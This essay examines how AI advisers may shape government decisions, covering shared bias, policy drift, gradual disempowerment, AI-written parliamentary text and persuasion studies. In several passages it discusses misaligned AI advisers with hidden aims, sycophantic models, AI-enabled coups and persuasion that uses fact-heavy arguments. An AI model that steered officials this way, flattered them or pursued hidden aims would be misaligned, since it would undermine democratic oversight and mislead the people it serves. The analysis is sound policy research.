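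Models already influence how people talk. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses became abruptly more common after its release. The analysis attributes the rise to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a model's word choices can spread to people's speech, but people may pick up a word far more easily than a view on policy.

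Officials may also lose practice in forming their own views. Sarah Hall, a British MP who uses AI for speeches, says that every half hour she saves on speechwriting goes to her constituents. This is a good use of AI if writing a speech is mostly typing, but if she would have worked out what she thought while writing, she loses that thinking too. In CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), Ben Carr, a Canadian MP who does not use AI himself, says that members can represent their communities while using it to generate "your thoughts and your views and your perspectives".

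There is little direct evidence that officials are losing the ability to weigh arguments, and any loss would take a long time to appear. Today's senior officials learned to do this before chatbots existed, so they can still tell when a draft has missed something. The people who now ask a chatbot for the first draft will replace them in the 2040s. By then, a department that wanted to stop using chatbots might have few people who could do the work without them.

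### Why more officials would not cancel the bias

Large organisations often protect themselves from individual mistakes by consulting many people. This works when the mistakes differ, because an official who guesses too high offsets one who guesses too low, but it does not correct a mistake they all share.

Suppose n officials each estimate the cost of a programme. Each makes a random error of typical size σ, independent of the others, and all of them share a bias b because they use the same model. The expected squared error of their average is:

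b² + σ²/n

With σ = 10 and b = 2, the figures are as follows.

| Officials | Squared error without shared bias | Squared error with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.01 |

The bias adds little to one official's error, but it makes up nearly all of the error when ten thousand officials' estimates are averaged, and recruiting more officials would not reduce it. The bias would also be hard to notice within a single office. Even an auditor who knew the true costs would need about a hundred estimates to distinguish a bias of 2 clearly from random errors of 10.

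An AI adviser might also make each official more consistent. If it halved σ to 5 and introduced the bias of 2, a single official's squared error would fall from 100 to 29, but the squared error of a hundred officials' average would rise from 1 to 4.25. With these numbers, the average of unaided officials is more accurate for any group of at least 19. A department that tested the tool on individual officials could correctly conclude that it helped them, give it to everyone and end up with a less accurate average.

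This matters where errors average out, as they might in a national budget built from thousands of small forecasts. It matters much less when an official decides whether one disabled applicant should receive a benefit. That applicant gains nothing if another official makes the opposite mistake about somebody else, so for her the more consistent official is better. The example also assumes that the unaided officials share no bias, though they probably share some.

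### How far practice could drift

A bias can accumulate over time as well as across offices. Suppose official practice moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the position the model is biased towards in each policy cycle, such as an annual budget or a revision of guidance. After ten cycles, practice has moved about 40% of the original distance (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although no single step was large enough to cause an argument.

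Voters, courts and newspapers push back. Put the voters' position at 0, the model's at 1 and current practice at x, and suppose that each cycle also pulls practice 15% of the way back to the voters. The change in one cycle is then:

0.05(1 − x) − 0.15x

This is zero when x is 0.25, so practice settles a quarter of the way from the voters' position to the model's. It covers most of that distance within ten cycles. Democratic pressure limits the drift in this example but doesn't eliminate it, because the model influences practice again in every cycle.

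The percentages are invented, and the result depends on their ratio. If the pull from voters fell to 5%, practice would settle halfway between the two positions, and at 1% it would settle about five-sixths of the way to the model's position.

Voters use chatbots too, so their position might also move. If it moved 40% of the way to the model's position and the pull stayed at 15%, practice would settle 55% of the way there. The gap between government and voters would then be 15 points, compared with 25 when the voters didn't move. Polls would show a government closer to its citizens' views, even though both had moved further toward the model's position. Whether that is a loss depends on why the voters changed their minds, which polls would not show either.

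### Gradual disempowerment and the state

Some researchers expect citizens' influence on government to weaken as AI improves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a conference version of their paper on "gradual disempowerment", that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, without a sudden takeover.

Their argument about the state starts from its need for workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and clerks to run its offices. Even a ruler who cares nothing for these people has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, since they can strike, desert or resign. Once AI systems can do most of this work, the government needs the people less and is harmed less if they refuse to do it. Elections might continue, but voters would have little other leverage over the government.

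States now rely on people for judgement, among other work. In the scenario, politicians still formally decide, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. An official who thinks a policy is cruel can now delay it, argue against it or leak it. If her department could easily do without her advice, her objection would matter less.

The full argument concerns AI systems that can replace people across most of the economy. Today's governments are funded largely by taxes on people's work, so they still have this reason to listen to them. But the drift in the previous example requires only that officials depend on AI for judgement, which could happen well before governments stop depending on workers for revenue.

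*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, argues that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. The critic cannot see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned, because they could ask truthful advisers what was about to happen to them and are few enough to agree on a response. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

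The critic also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, the critic argues, so it could be a grave mistake to keep power from well-aligned systems that would govern better. And because the process is gradual, governments could study problems as they appear and respond knowing more than anyone does now.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who once had considerable influence over customs duties but now has almost none. He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the institution, the people formally in charge might end up approving whatever it produced. If it served one person, such as the president, a republic would be turning into a personal dictatorship. The critic asked why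 officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

Another commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. This history counts against the idea that rulers fail to notice when they are losing power, but it supports Kulveit's more modest point that a state can keep acting in someone's name long after that person has stopped deciding anything.

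Another reply was that political leaders regularly listen to bad advisers even now. The critic had partly anticipated this in a more favourable version of the argument, in which states come to prefer AI that flatters their motives and justifies what they already want to do. A truthful adviser would be of little help to leaders who chose such a system instead.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether everyone, including the most powerful, would lose control. They are much closer on what would happen to ordinary citizens. The critic accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after people whose work they no longer need, and calls the result concentration of power. In either outcome, citizens would have less influence over their government.

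Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the original paper on gradual disempowerment and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people organise, resist and reinterpret what is happening.

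Officials' use of AI already faces some opposition. South Korean politicians attacked their president over "I asked Gemini", and a Dutch newspaper embarrassed the prime minister, Rob Jetten, by revealing that AI had written many of his social media posts, though he plans to carry on. Both disputes concerned AI use that people could see. Protesters would have very little to organise against if the problem were a mild slant in the ordering of a thousand briefs.

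### AI-written text in parliaments and ministries

Gradual influence is easiest to measure in official text. For *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, The Economist ran British parliamentary debates through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and found that AI had drafted about one word in ten, up from almost none in 2024. Pangram flagged Australian and Canadian members' speeches at about three times the British rate. More than half of British MPs barely used AI for speeches, while a smaller group used it heavily. The Economist also cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament.

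In the Netherlands, journalists found AI-generated text in speeches by 68 of the 150 members of the lower house, according to Anews' *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (2026). All 68 acknowledged using AI but said it mainly helped them improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments. The first two uses are fairly harmless. But refining an argument can mean tidying its grammar or replacing a weak reason with one the speaker would never have thought of, and AI-text detectors cannot show which happened.

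Ministries write most of the policies that governments carry out, but they are harder to study. The Brussels Times' *Belgian lawmakers are increasingly using AI to write questions for government* reports an analysis of 491 written questions from MPs to the federal government. The analysis found that AI had written 22.5% of the questions entirely and another 20.4% partly, as well as all or part of 7.7% of the ministers' replies. In some exchanges, a chatbot may have helped to write both the question meant to hold a minister to account and the minister's reply.

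Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements from Westminster, which normally come from ministers, and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained a classifier on texts from before 2021 and on AI-written versions of the same texts, then used it to count later documents with at least one paragraph that looked AI-written. The British share rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5% in the first four months of 2026, and the Swedish share from 1% in the 2021–22 session to 9.4% in 2025–26. None of the texts included a disclosure of AI use.

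ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so that year's figure shows the British classifier's rate of false alarms. If we correct for these, AI had probably helped to write about 13% of the 2026 statements. This estimate is uncertain because the British rate had already risen to 3.5% in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so official style must have been changing a little for other reasons. Suvanto and colleagues also classified whole documents instead of paragraphs, which produced almost no false alarms. On this measure, they flagged 2.1% of the British statements and 6.5% of the Swedish motions in the latest period.

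Officials can adopt AI quickly without changing their views, since even a speech written entirely by AI can express what the speaker already believed. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) measured a quick change of style in American congressional press releases, but warns that this does not show that a machine replaced any member or staff writer.

Research on other kinds of writing gives mixed evidence on whether models make content more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which writing with a model made argumentative essays less diverse across authors. In another experiment, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. But in an analysis of 880,000 texts, core content stayed the same even as style converged. On this evidence, officials are likely to come to share a style. They may also come to share opinions, but the evidence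 for that is much weaker.

AI might represent a range of views better than politicians do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties discussing 12 legislative projects, with an AI mediator writing short statements to bridge their differences. In general, these statements captured more of a party's internal diversity than its own press release did, though the advantage varied between parties. The comparison favoured the mediator, because the lawmakers were also AI systems and a press release is supposed to hide a party's disagreements. Still, the result suggests that the narrowing of views depends partly on what people ask a model to write. For example, a minister who asks for one confident recommendation will see fewer views than one who asks what her party disagrees about.

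### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that included very high rates on some poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers soon worked out that, for countries with large trade surpluses, the administration had divided the American goods deficit with each country by American imports from it, then halved the result. If a country sold the United States $10 billion of goods and bought $4 billion, the deficit was $6 billion, or 60% of imports, and the tariff was 30%.

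When people asked several chatbots how to fix trade deficits, the chatbots gave much the same formula, and many people concluded that officials had also asked a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch finds this plausible but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Dividing a trade deficit by imports is one of the simplest ways to express it as a percentage, so an official could easily have thought of it. Chatbots and officials may also have drawn on the same earlier writing about trade. Settling the question would require a dated prompt or an early draft.

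If officials did use a chatbot, much of the fault was theirs. The chatbots' answers had included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, but the policy did not reflect them. Caveats could easily be lost this way in an ordinary office, because a percentage is easier to fit into a table than three paragraphs of warnings. Checking the answer against a second chatbot might have given officials false comfort, since the second could have produced the same formula.

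### Telling bias from better reasoning

A change in how officials reason is not necessarily bad. Suppose a transport ministry begins to give more weight to bus passengers after it adopts an AI adviser. The model may be biased towards buses, or the officials may have neglected buses for years because most of them drive or take the train from prosperous suburbs.

On questions of fact, results can eventually show which of these explanations is right. If forecasts of bus use become more accurate, the model has improved the ministry's reasoning. But the dispute is often about values, such as how much a shorter journey matters for a cleaner compared with a banker, and no later observation will show who was right.

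One can still test whether the model responds to the right things. Its advice should change when the number of passengers changes, but not when only the minister's name changes. AlgorithmWatch's tests use this approach, which is good at exposing erratic answers and sycophancy. It will miss a steady slant, because a model that always puts new construction ahead of existing tenants is consistent. To find that kind of slant, officials would have to compare several ways of ordering the priorities and decide which they would have chosen.

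A change in how officials reason may lack democratic authority even if it is wise. A ministry that starts to give much more weight to the interests of people who will live in 2150 may well be right, but it would be making a large political choice, which parliament should have the chance to debate. A minister can defend that choice, and voters can reverse it, only if somebody knows about it.

Models could correct some existing prejudice. In the earlier calculation, suppose the unaided officials share a bias of 3, because they come from similar families and universities, and the model replaces it with a bias of 2. The squared error for a very large group then falls from about 9 to about 4. A model could also reduce the difference between harsh and lenient officials, so that an applicant's outcome depended less on which official handled her form. AlgorithmWatch itself does not claim that chatbots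 bring new faults into government, since bias and hidden influence were already there.

I expect these gains to be uneven, however, and a sycophantic model is least likely to correct the people who most need correcting. If an official asks why claimants from a certain district are so often dishonest, the model may list reasons without questioning whether the claim is true. Models have also learned from a great deal of text by people much like the officials, so they may share some of the officials' prejudices.

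Reviewing documents one by one will not show which of these things is happening. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that essays can improve in quality while becoming more alike in structure, and that marking them only for quality would miss the growing similarity. A permanent secretary who read fifty good briefs, each on a different subject, might miss it too.

Officials can usually trace an ordinary policy change to an event, such as a new government, a court ruling or a bridge collapse, and say who decided what and why. Drift caused by a model would instead begin when an office adopted the model, and would be smaller in offices that used it less. It would appear under ministers of different parties who had no shared reason to want it. Above all, it would shift again when the office switched to another model, even though nothing else had changed.

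Britain may have accidentally created a rough experiment of this kind. Its in-house chatbot, Redbox, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and the government was winding it down by October. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Cabinet Office then turned to Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. Researchers could compare how each department ordered and weighed similar considerations in its papers before and after the switch. Because the two departments do very different work, researchers would mainly have to compare each with its own earlier papers, and they would miss any slant that all the models share. They would also need the internal drafts and a record of who used which tool, but the government has already rejected broader requests for officials' chatbot prompts as "vexatious".

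## The case for adopting AI in government despite the risks

A government also takes a risk when it refuses to use AI. If a benefits office turns down an AI program that would have found underpaid claimants, those people stay underpaid, and the press is unlikely to report this as an AI failure. Some supporters of adoption argue that delay will do governments more harm than adoption, because AI is about to make their work much harder. Others point out that leaders have always relied on biased advisers, and that most democracies have coped.

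### Why delay could be more dangerous

Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes the most developed case against delay. Vaintrob takes the dangers of AI seriously, and she wrote the paper for Forethought, the research group behind the report on AI-enabled coups. She focuses on the US federal government and uses "adoption" to cover both individual officials using better assistants and agencies automating whole procedures. For example, the agency that enforces export controls could use AI to watch for breaches, and the financial regulator could use it to scan markets for manipulation.

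When Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. Public-sector workers also reported using AI less than most Americans did. She blames old computer systems, a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing rules and undigitised records. Officials also have little reason to experiment, since they gain little from success and could suffer for failure. Most of these problems are older than AI, so she expected them to last and the government to fall further behind.

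She adds that even a fixed delay creates a growing gap if AI improves faster and faster. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and the government runs two years behind private companies. When the companies' systems score 4 on some scale, the government's score 1, a gap of 3. Two years later the scores are 16 and 4, a gap of 12. But the ratio is still four to one, so how much the growing gap matters depends on the task. An agency that defends its network against better-equipped hackers may care mainly about the ratio, in which case it would be no worse off. A regulator that has to review everything the companies produce would see its backlog grow from 3 to 12.

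Vaintrob worries most that the government will be unable to handle crises that AI causes, such as wars, economic breakdown or the loss of human control over advanced systems. These could arrive quickly and be hard for officials to understand. A law that requires companies to test their models achieves little if nobody in government can tell whether they ran the tests properly. An agency can't acquire that ability at short notice, because it must hire and vet people, train existing staff and update sensitive systems.

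She also expects AI to move power away from elected institutions. Companies that use it well could make huge profits and spend some of them on lobbying. Those that sell it to the government could gain even more influence, because an agency with no experts of its own can't easily judge a product, compare it with a rival's or manage without it. Power could also shift within the state. A department that uses AI much better than the others can take on more work and may gain more authority, even if nobody planned it. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment fear that citizens will lose control of the state. If Vaintrob is right, the state could also lose control of companies, which would leave voters with less power even if elections worked perfectly.

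Finally, a government that waits may have to adopt AI in a hurry. Starting early gives an agency time to test systems, learn from small mistakes and train its own experts, steps it would be tempted to skip in an emergency. By then the systems will probably be more capable and more dangerous when they fail, and fewer companies may be selling them, which would leave the agency with less bargaining power.

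Some simple algebra shows how much this last argument has to establish. Let a be the harm from gradual adoption now and b the harm from a rushed rollout. Let p be the chance that a department which waits will rush later, and q the chance that a department which starts now will rush later anyway. Starting now does less harm when:

a < (p − q)b

If a rushed rollout does four times as much harm as a gradual one, an early start reduces expected harm only if it lowers the chance of a rush by more than 25 percentage points. Lowering it from 40% to 10% would be enough, but lowering it to 20% would not. The calculation leaves out the benefits of using AI in the meantime, which favour starting now, and the possibility that safer systems will become available, which favours waiting.

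Vaintrob doesn't estimate these quantities, but she recognises that q is not zero. She warns that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than the government can safely handle. If that happened often, early adoption would cause the rush it was meant to prevent.

She concedes several other dangers. Whoever controls the government's AI could influence what it does, perhaps in ways that later officials would find very hard to reverse. Automated military processes could escalate a conflict. Foreign governments might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Federal spending would probably attract more investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. She thinks careful preparation can reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

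This is why Vaintrob does not call for a general speed-up. She argues that nobody can set the pace of adoption across the whole federal government, and that a blanket policy in either direction would do needless damage. Speeding everything up could override an important safety measure for a negligible gain, while slowing everything down could block tools that are useful and fairly safe. She would judge each measure separately, starting with those that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring engineers who can get useful tools working and recognise bad ones.

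This is sensible, but judging measures one at a time can miss risks to the government as a whole. Vaintrob recommends, for instance, letting agencies rely on each other's approval of a system instead of repeating the whole process. That would save a lot of work, but a mistaken approval would then spread from one agency to the rest. Ten purchases could also each pass a careful review and still leave the government dependent on one company. Vaintrob wants to avoid such dependence, so somebody would also have to review the purchases together.

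### Tools for judgement and cooperation

The risks also depend on what kind of AI a government adopts. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, published Qureshi's profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. Qureshi argues for speeding up particular tools rather than AI in general.

The profile first argues that institutions make bad decisions without AI. They ignored climate scientists for decades, responded poorly to early warnings about COVID-19, and started wars that every side later regretted. If advanced AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, governments may have months rather than years to make decisions, with more at stake.

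Qureshi thinks two groups of tools could help. Epistemic tools help people work out what is true or likely to happen. They include fact-checkers, systems that forecast a policy's effects and, more speculatively, tools for reasoning about ethics. Coordination tools help groups with competing interests reach agreements and keep them. An AI could simulate thousands of hours of negotiation to find a deal that each side would accept, or monitor whether both sides were complying with a treaty. It might also let one country check whether another was building a dangerous weapon without learning that country's other secrets.

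In support, Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they can't share information or make believable promises, even though a settlement would leave both sides better off. Suppose two states are fighting over territory worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from fighting. No division of the territory can give both of them 55, so they can't reach a deal. If a forecast that both trusted brought each estimate down to 60%, each would expect only 40 from a war, and an equal split would be better for both.

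The forecast could prevent a war even if it were wrong. If it wrongly gave one side a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%, they would expect 50 and 10 from fighting, and could still settle. The side that the forecast underrated might get a worse deal than it deserved, but there would be no war. In this case, a biased adviser could do more good than no common adviser. This would work only if both governments believed the forecast, and a leader who suspected a bias would have good reason to doubt it.

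Qureshi accepts that companies may build many of these tools anyway but argues that the timing matters, since the technology behind the mRNA vaccines was proven by the mid-2000s but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Companies also have much more reason to build a forecaster for financial traders than one for a flood agency. One risk is that work on these tools could speed up dangerous AI, since a system that forecasts well might also plan well. Qureshi expects the effect on the overall pace of AI to be very small, given the billions already going into the field, and suggests choosing safer projects, such as fact-checkers.

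Some people would use the tools to do harm. A group with much better forecasts or negotiators than its rivals could gain an unfair advantage or, in an extreme case, seize power. Qureshi still expects more good than harm, because most bad decisions seem to come from misunderstanding and failed cooperation rather than malice. To keep any single group from getting ahead, Qureshi recommends giving many institutions access to the tools.

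That assumption may be reasonable for people in general, but it is less safe for heads of government, who can do far more damage if they are the exception. Wide access also has a drawback, because a fact-checker that every ministry trusted would spread its mistakes to all of them. The profile calls the whole field immature and says that some of the work could have negative effects. It suggests that perhaps a few hundred more people should work on it for now, though it notes that some researchers, including some at Forethought, would like many more.

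### Would a government that depends on AI regulate it?

When Vaintrob shared her essay on an online forum, one critic argued that adoption could make good regulation less likely, because officials who used AI every day would be reluctant to make their own work harder by restricting the companies that supplied it. Vaintrob suggests in the essay that Microsoft may benefit from its entrenched position in the US government at the country's expense, and the critic asked why AI companies would not end up in the same position.

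She shared this worry but thought the alternative was worse. Without AI, she replied, the government would regulate ineffectively or leave the job to private companies. Companies would also have much more influence over an agency with no experts of its own or with only one supplier.

Her reply is a good argument for hiring experts and buying from several companies, but a weaker one for putting AI in every office. The government could employ a hundred people who understood these systems thoroughly while most departments used them very little. It would then have the knowledge to regulate AI without depending on it so much. However, experts who only test a system in a laboratory may miss problems that appear when thousands of officials use it for real work.

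The critic also thought that willingness to regulate was scarcer than competence. The critic considered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, competent enough, and polls suggested that most of the public supported regulation. She answered that the government needs both, that it was not on track to become competent, and that nobody should be confident about how willing it will be. Another commenter suggested that competence could produce willingness, since people often oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it. The critic called this a very roundabout way to get a law passed, because making the government more competent would take years and the public would take still longer to notice.

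SB 1047 is good evidence that legislators can write an AI safety bill without using much AI themselves. It offers little evidence about whether a government could enforce one, because it never became law. Inspectors might have to examine thousands of pages of test results and search records of AI systems' actions for signs of trouble. AI could help them a great deal with this, so the case for adopting AI is stronger for enforcing the rules than for writing them.

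The critic also objected to hiring engineers, claiming that people who work on AI tend to favour regulation less than the general public does, so bringing more of them into government might weaken regulation. She replied that without them, the government would have to rely on outside experts to evaluate models and recommend policies. Many of those experts might work for the companies concerned, so her argument seems stronger, though neither of them offered figures.

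The critic found it plausible that gradual adoption is safer than a rush, but said the essay supported this only with speculation. She also found it odd that a conspicuous failure would make officials rush to use AI. The writer replied that she meant other kinds of failure, such as a foreign hack that exposed weak government systems, or a terrorist attack that an agency had been too slow to prevent. This makes a rush easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that agencies have fewer accidents when they adopt a technology gradually. The writer said she was more confident about this point than about some others, but didn't argue it further.

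Researchers could look for evidence in older technology, for example by comparing agencies that phased in automated benefit payments with agencies that introduced them all at once. But agencies often rush because they are already in trouble, and those agencies might have had more failures even if they had phased the payments in.

Another objection was that a more effective government is not always good, because governments often act against their own people. She agreed and was somewhat worried about this, but left it out of the essay because having almost no governance of AI seemed worse. This is a large omission. Forethought's own report on coups describes a president who uses AI so that he no longer needs the officials who could once refuse his orders. The more widely his government had already adopted AI, the easier this would be. Engineers in the executive branch would be little protection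 if the president could dismiss them.

She also said she had emphasised the benefits because her readers already thought a lot about the risks. That was reasonable for those readers, but as a result the essay does not weigh the benefits against the risks, and neither do the replies.

### US adoption since 2025

Part of Vaintrob's forecast can now be checked, more than a year later. Brookings' counts imply that federal agencies added between 1,400 and 1,500 uses of AI to their lists in each of the two years after 2023. That is rapid growth from a low base, but it is not speeding up.

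The Pentagon has moved quickly to adopt AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the department's network, and that he planned to "make all appropriate data" from military computer systems available to AI. The same post notes that the government has created a Tech Force of about 1,000 specialists to speed up its use of AI. This only slightly eases the talent shortage that Vaintrob had complained about, since an even split among the 41 agencies in Brookings' count would give each about 24 specialists.

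The government has not stood still, but private companies may have moved faster, so these facts do not refute Vaintrob's prediction that the government would fall further behind them. She also noted that the military was ahead, with 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, and that civilian agencies were especially slow. She allowed that the gap might stop growing if AI became a top national priority, which is roughly how the Trump administration has treated it.

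The figures fit her fear that government will rush to adopt AI better than her forecast that it will move slowly, because agencies are using important systems before fully documenting their risks. Brookings found that most of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about risk controls. Missing paperwork does not prove that a system is unsafe, and some agencies may have done the tests without reporting them.

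If that is right, her argument now has different implications for different agencies. An agency that still keeps most of its records on paper may need to move faster. The Pentagon has already started and is moving fast, so it can no longer avoid a rush by starting early. By her reasoning, it now needs testers and engineers more than it needs more AI.

### Leaders already have biased advisers

Human advisers have never been neutral. An admiral tends to want more ships, for example, while a treasury economist tends to focus on their cost. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* compared AI systems to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. The commenter argued that these advisers have considerable influence and that politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little,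 but that this has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advice to cause problems of about the same size.

The comparison between AI and human advisers is strongest where a leader knows each adviser's bias. A prime minister who has heard ten admirals ask for ships knows to discount the eleventh's request, and can ask the treasury for the opposite case. She can manage with several biased advisers if their biases differ and she knows them. Over time, ministers might learn the tendencies of Claude or Gemini in the same way. This might even be easier, since they could ask a model the same question a hundred times, which a human adviser would not tolerate.

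But the record of human advisers is worse than the commenter suggested. In January 1933, Franz von Papen and others close to Germany's president, Paul von Hindenburg, persuaded him to appoint Adolf Hitler as chancellor, arguing that conservatives in the cabinet would control him. Their advice was one of many causes that helped destroy German democracy. AI advisers that are only as dangerous as human ones could still contribute to a catastrophe.

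The post's author replied that AI would be both a chief assistant and a trusted expert, not just a technical adviser, and would summarise the documents and conversations that reached the leader. The author guessed that misaligned human advisers have done limited damage because each struggled to influence many other decision-makers, and because leaders still did most of the important thinking themselves, including judging whether a claim was true and what its source stood to gain. A capable AI could remove both protections by advising everybody and taking over much of that thinking.

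Thousands of officials already use the same few models, but there is much less sign that AI has taken over leaders' thinking. Sweden's prime minister asks chatbots for a second opinion, and Germany's digital minister goes back and forth with one on his ideas several times before he is satisfied. Both may misjudge how much the chatbot affects them, but they are clearly still taking part in the reasoning. The reply is therefore partly a description of the present and partly a prediction about much more capable systems.

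The commenter had said the comparison would hold unless carrying on as before became disastrous and the world became so strange that leaders could not understand events even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other. Leaders would then have to defer to their advisers on a massive scale. The commenter worried about this, and described the real problem as building AI advisers that people could trust once people were too weak to keep up.

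The commenter and the author therefore disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter was mostly thinking about systems like Agent-3 and Agent-4 in AI 2027, and the author about Agent-4 and Agent-5. Both thought Agent-4 and Agent-5 would tempt leaders to defer to them. The two still disagree mainly about how soon such systems will arrive and whether leaders will start to defer before they have to. For example, a busy minister might stop checking an AI's advice long before the subject becomes too hard for her.

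The commenter also expected developers to control their models' answers to the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. The author agreed that they would try, but was unsure how well they would succeed. If they did succeed, an official who asked whether a company's model was safe enough to buy would get an answer shaped by that company, on the subject where it has the most to gain.

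### AI as a normal technology

If AI changes government slowly enough, leaders may never lose the ability to follow events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the best-known argument for expecting slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that people should not treat AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

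Their argument separates the invention of a technology from its spread. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention, and a usable product built on it, such as a program that helps people write code, is the innovation. Diffusion comes later, as people start to use the product and then adapt their practices to it. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

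A model might pass a law examination and still be no use to a ministry that needs software to search its own files, respect its rules on secrecy and fit the way its lawyers work. Building that software and training the lawyers would take time. Meanwhile, auditors could find mistakes, courts could hear complaints, and parliament could change the rules. On this view, governments would adapt existing institutions to AI advisers, much as they did for earlier technologies.

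This works well for automated procedures but less well for advice. A president can consult a chatbot on a phone, without new software, training or a contract. Trump could ask Grok about Venezuela without waiting for any department to adopt it. Such private consultation can spread through a government much faster than official systems, and auditors and courts may never see it.

The two main arguments for adoption are hard to combine. Vaintrob thinks governments must hurry because AI could soon change the world faster than officials can respond. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have more time, so delay does less harm and they are less likely to rush. Someone who is unsure which view is correct can still favour gradual adoption, but can't rely fully on both arguments.

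*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It especially rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. This criticism is fair when applied to misaligned advisers. A ministry that used a model with a hidden aim for ten years would benefit from the slow pace only if somebody found the aim in that time. The reply still argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because such an unusual technology makes it more important for the United States not to slow its own defences.

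Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, followed it with a companion guide that September, and plan to expand it into a book.

### What the supporters accept and deny

The supporters of adoption accept more of the warnings than one might expect.

| Premise of the warnings | The argument that delay costs more | The argument that leaders already have biased advisers |
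|---|---|---|
| AI advice may be biased, or may serve someone else's aims | Accepts it | Accepts it, and says the same of human advice |
| AI may become far more capable within years | Depends on it | Works best if this does not happen soon |
| Officials will defer too much | Treats it as a risk that in-house experts can reduce | Denies it while leaders can follow events, but fears it afterwards |
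| Keeping AI out of government would be safer | Denies it | Does not address it |

Few critics hold the last premise. Most want precautions rather than a ban, and according to the LessWrong post, officials who refuse to use AI will lose ground to those who accept it. The larger conflict between the warnings and the case for adoption is over whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Vaintrob's argument depends on experts being able to recognise a faulty system, and the comparison with human advisers depends on leaders being able to weigh one opinion against another. If neither group can tell a bad answer from a good one, these checks offer little protection.

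## Whether AI advice changes what people decide

In experiments, AI advice often changes people's opinions and sometimes their choices. Most of these experiments involve members of the public in a single session with little at stake, so they are better evidence about people in general than about officials.

The two risks also depend on different kinds of influence. A misaligned adviser would have to persuade a leader who has good reasons to resist, such as the politician who had trusted his human adviser for years. Gradual drift requires only a small influence that officials don't notice, as long as its effect lasts until they next consult the model.

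### Models that try to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. One month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

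The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, and supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. An AI adviser would therefore not need to know much about a minister's psychology to influence her. A long list of relevant facts, which ministers already ask their advisers for, could be more effective.

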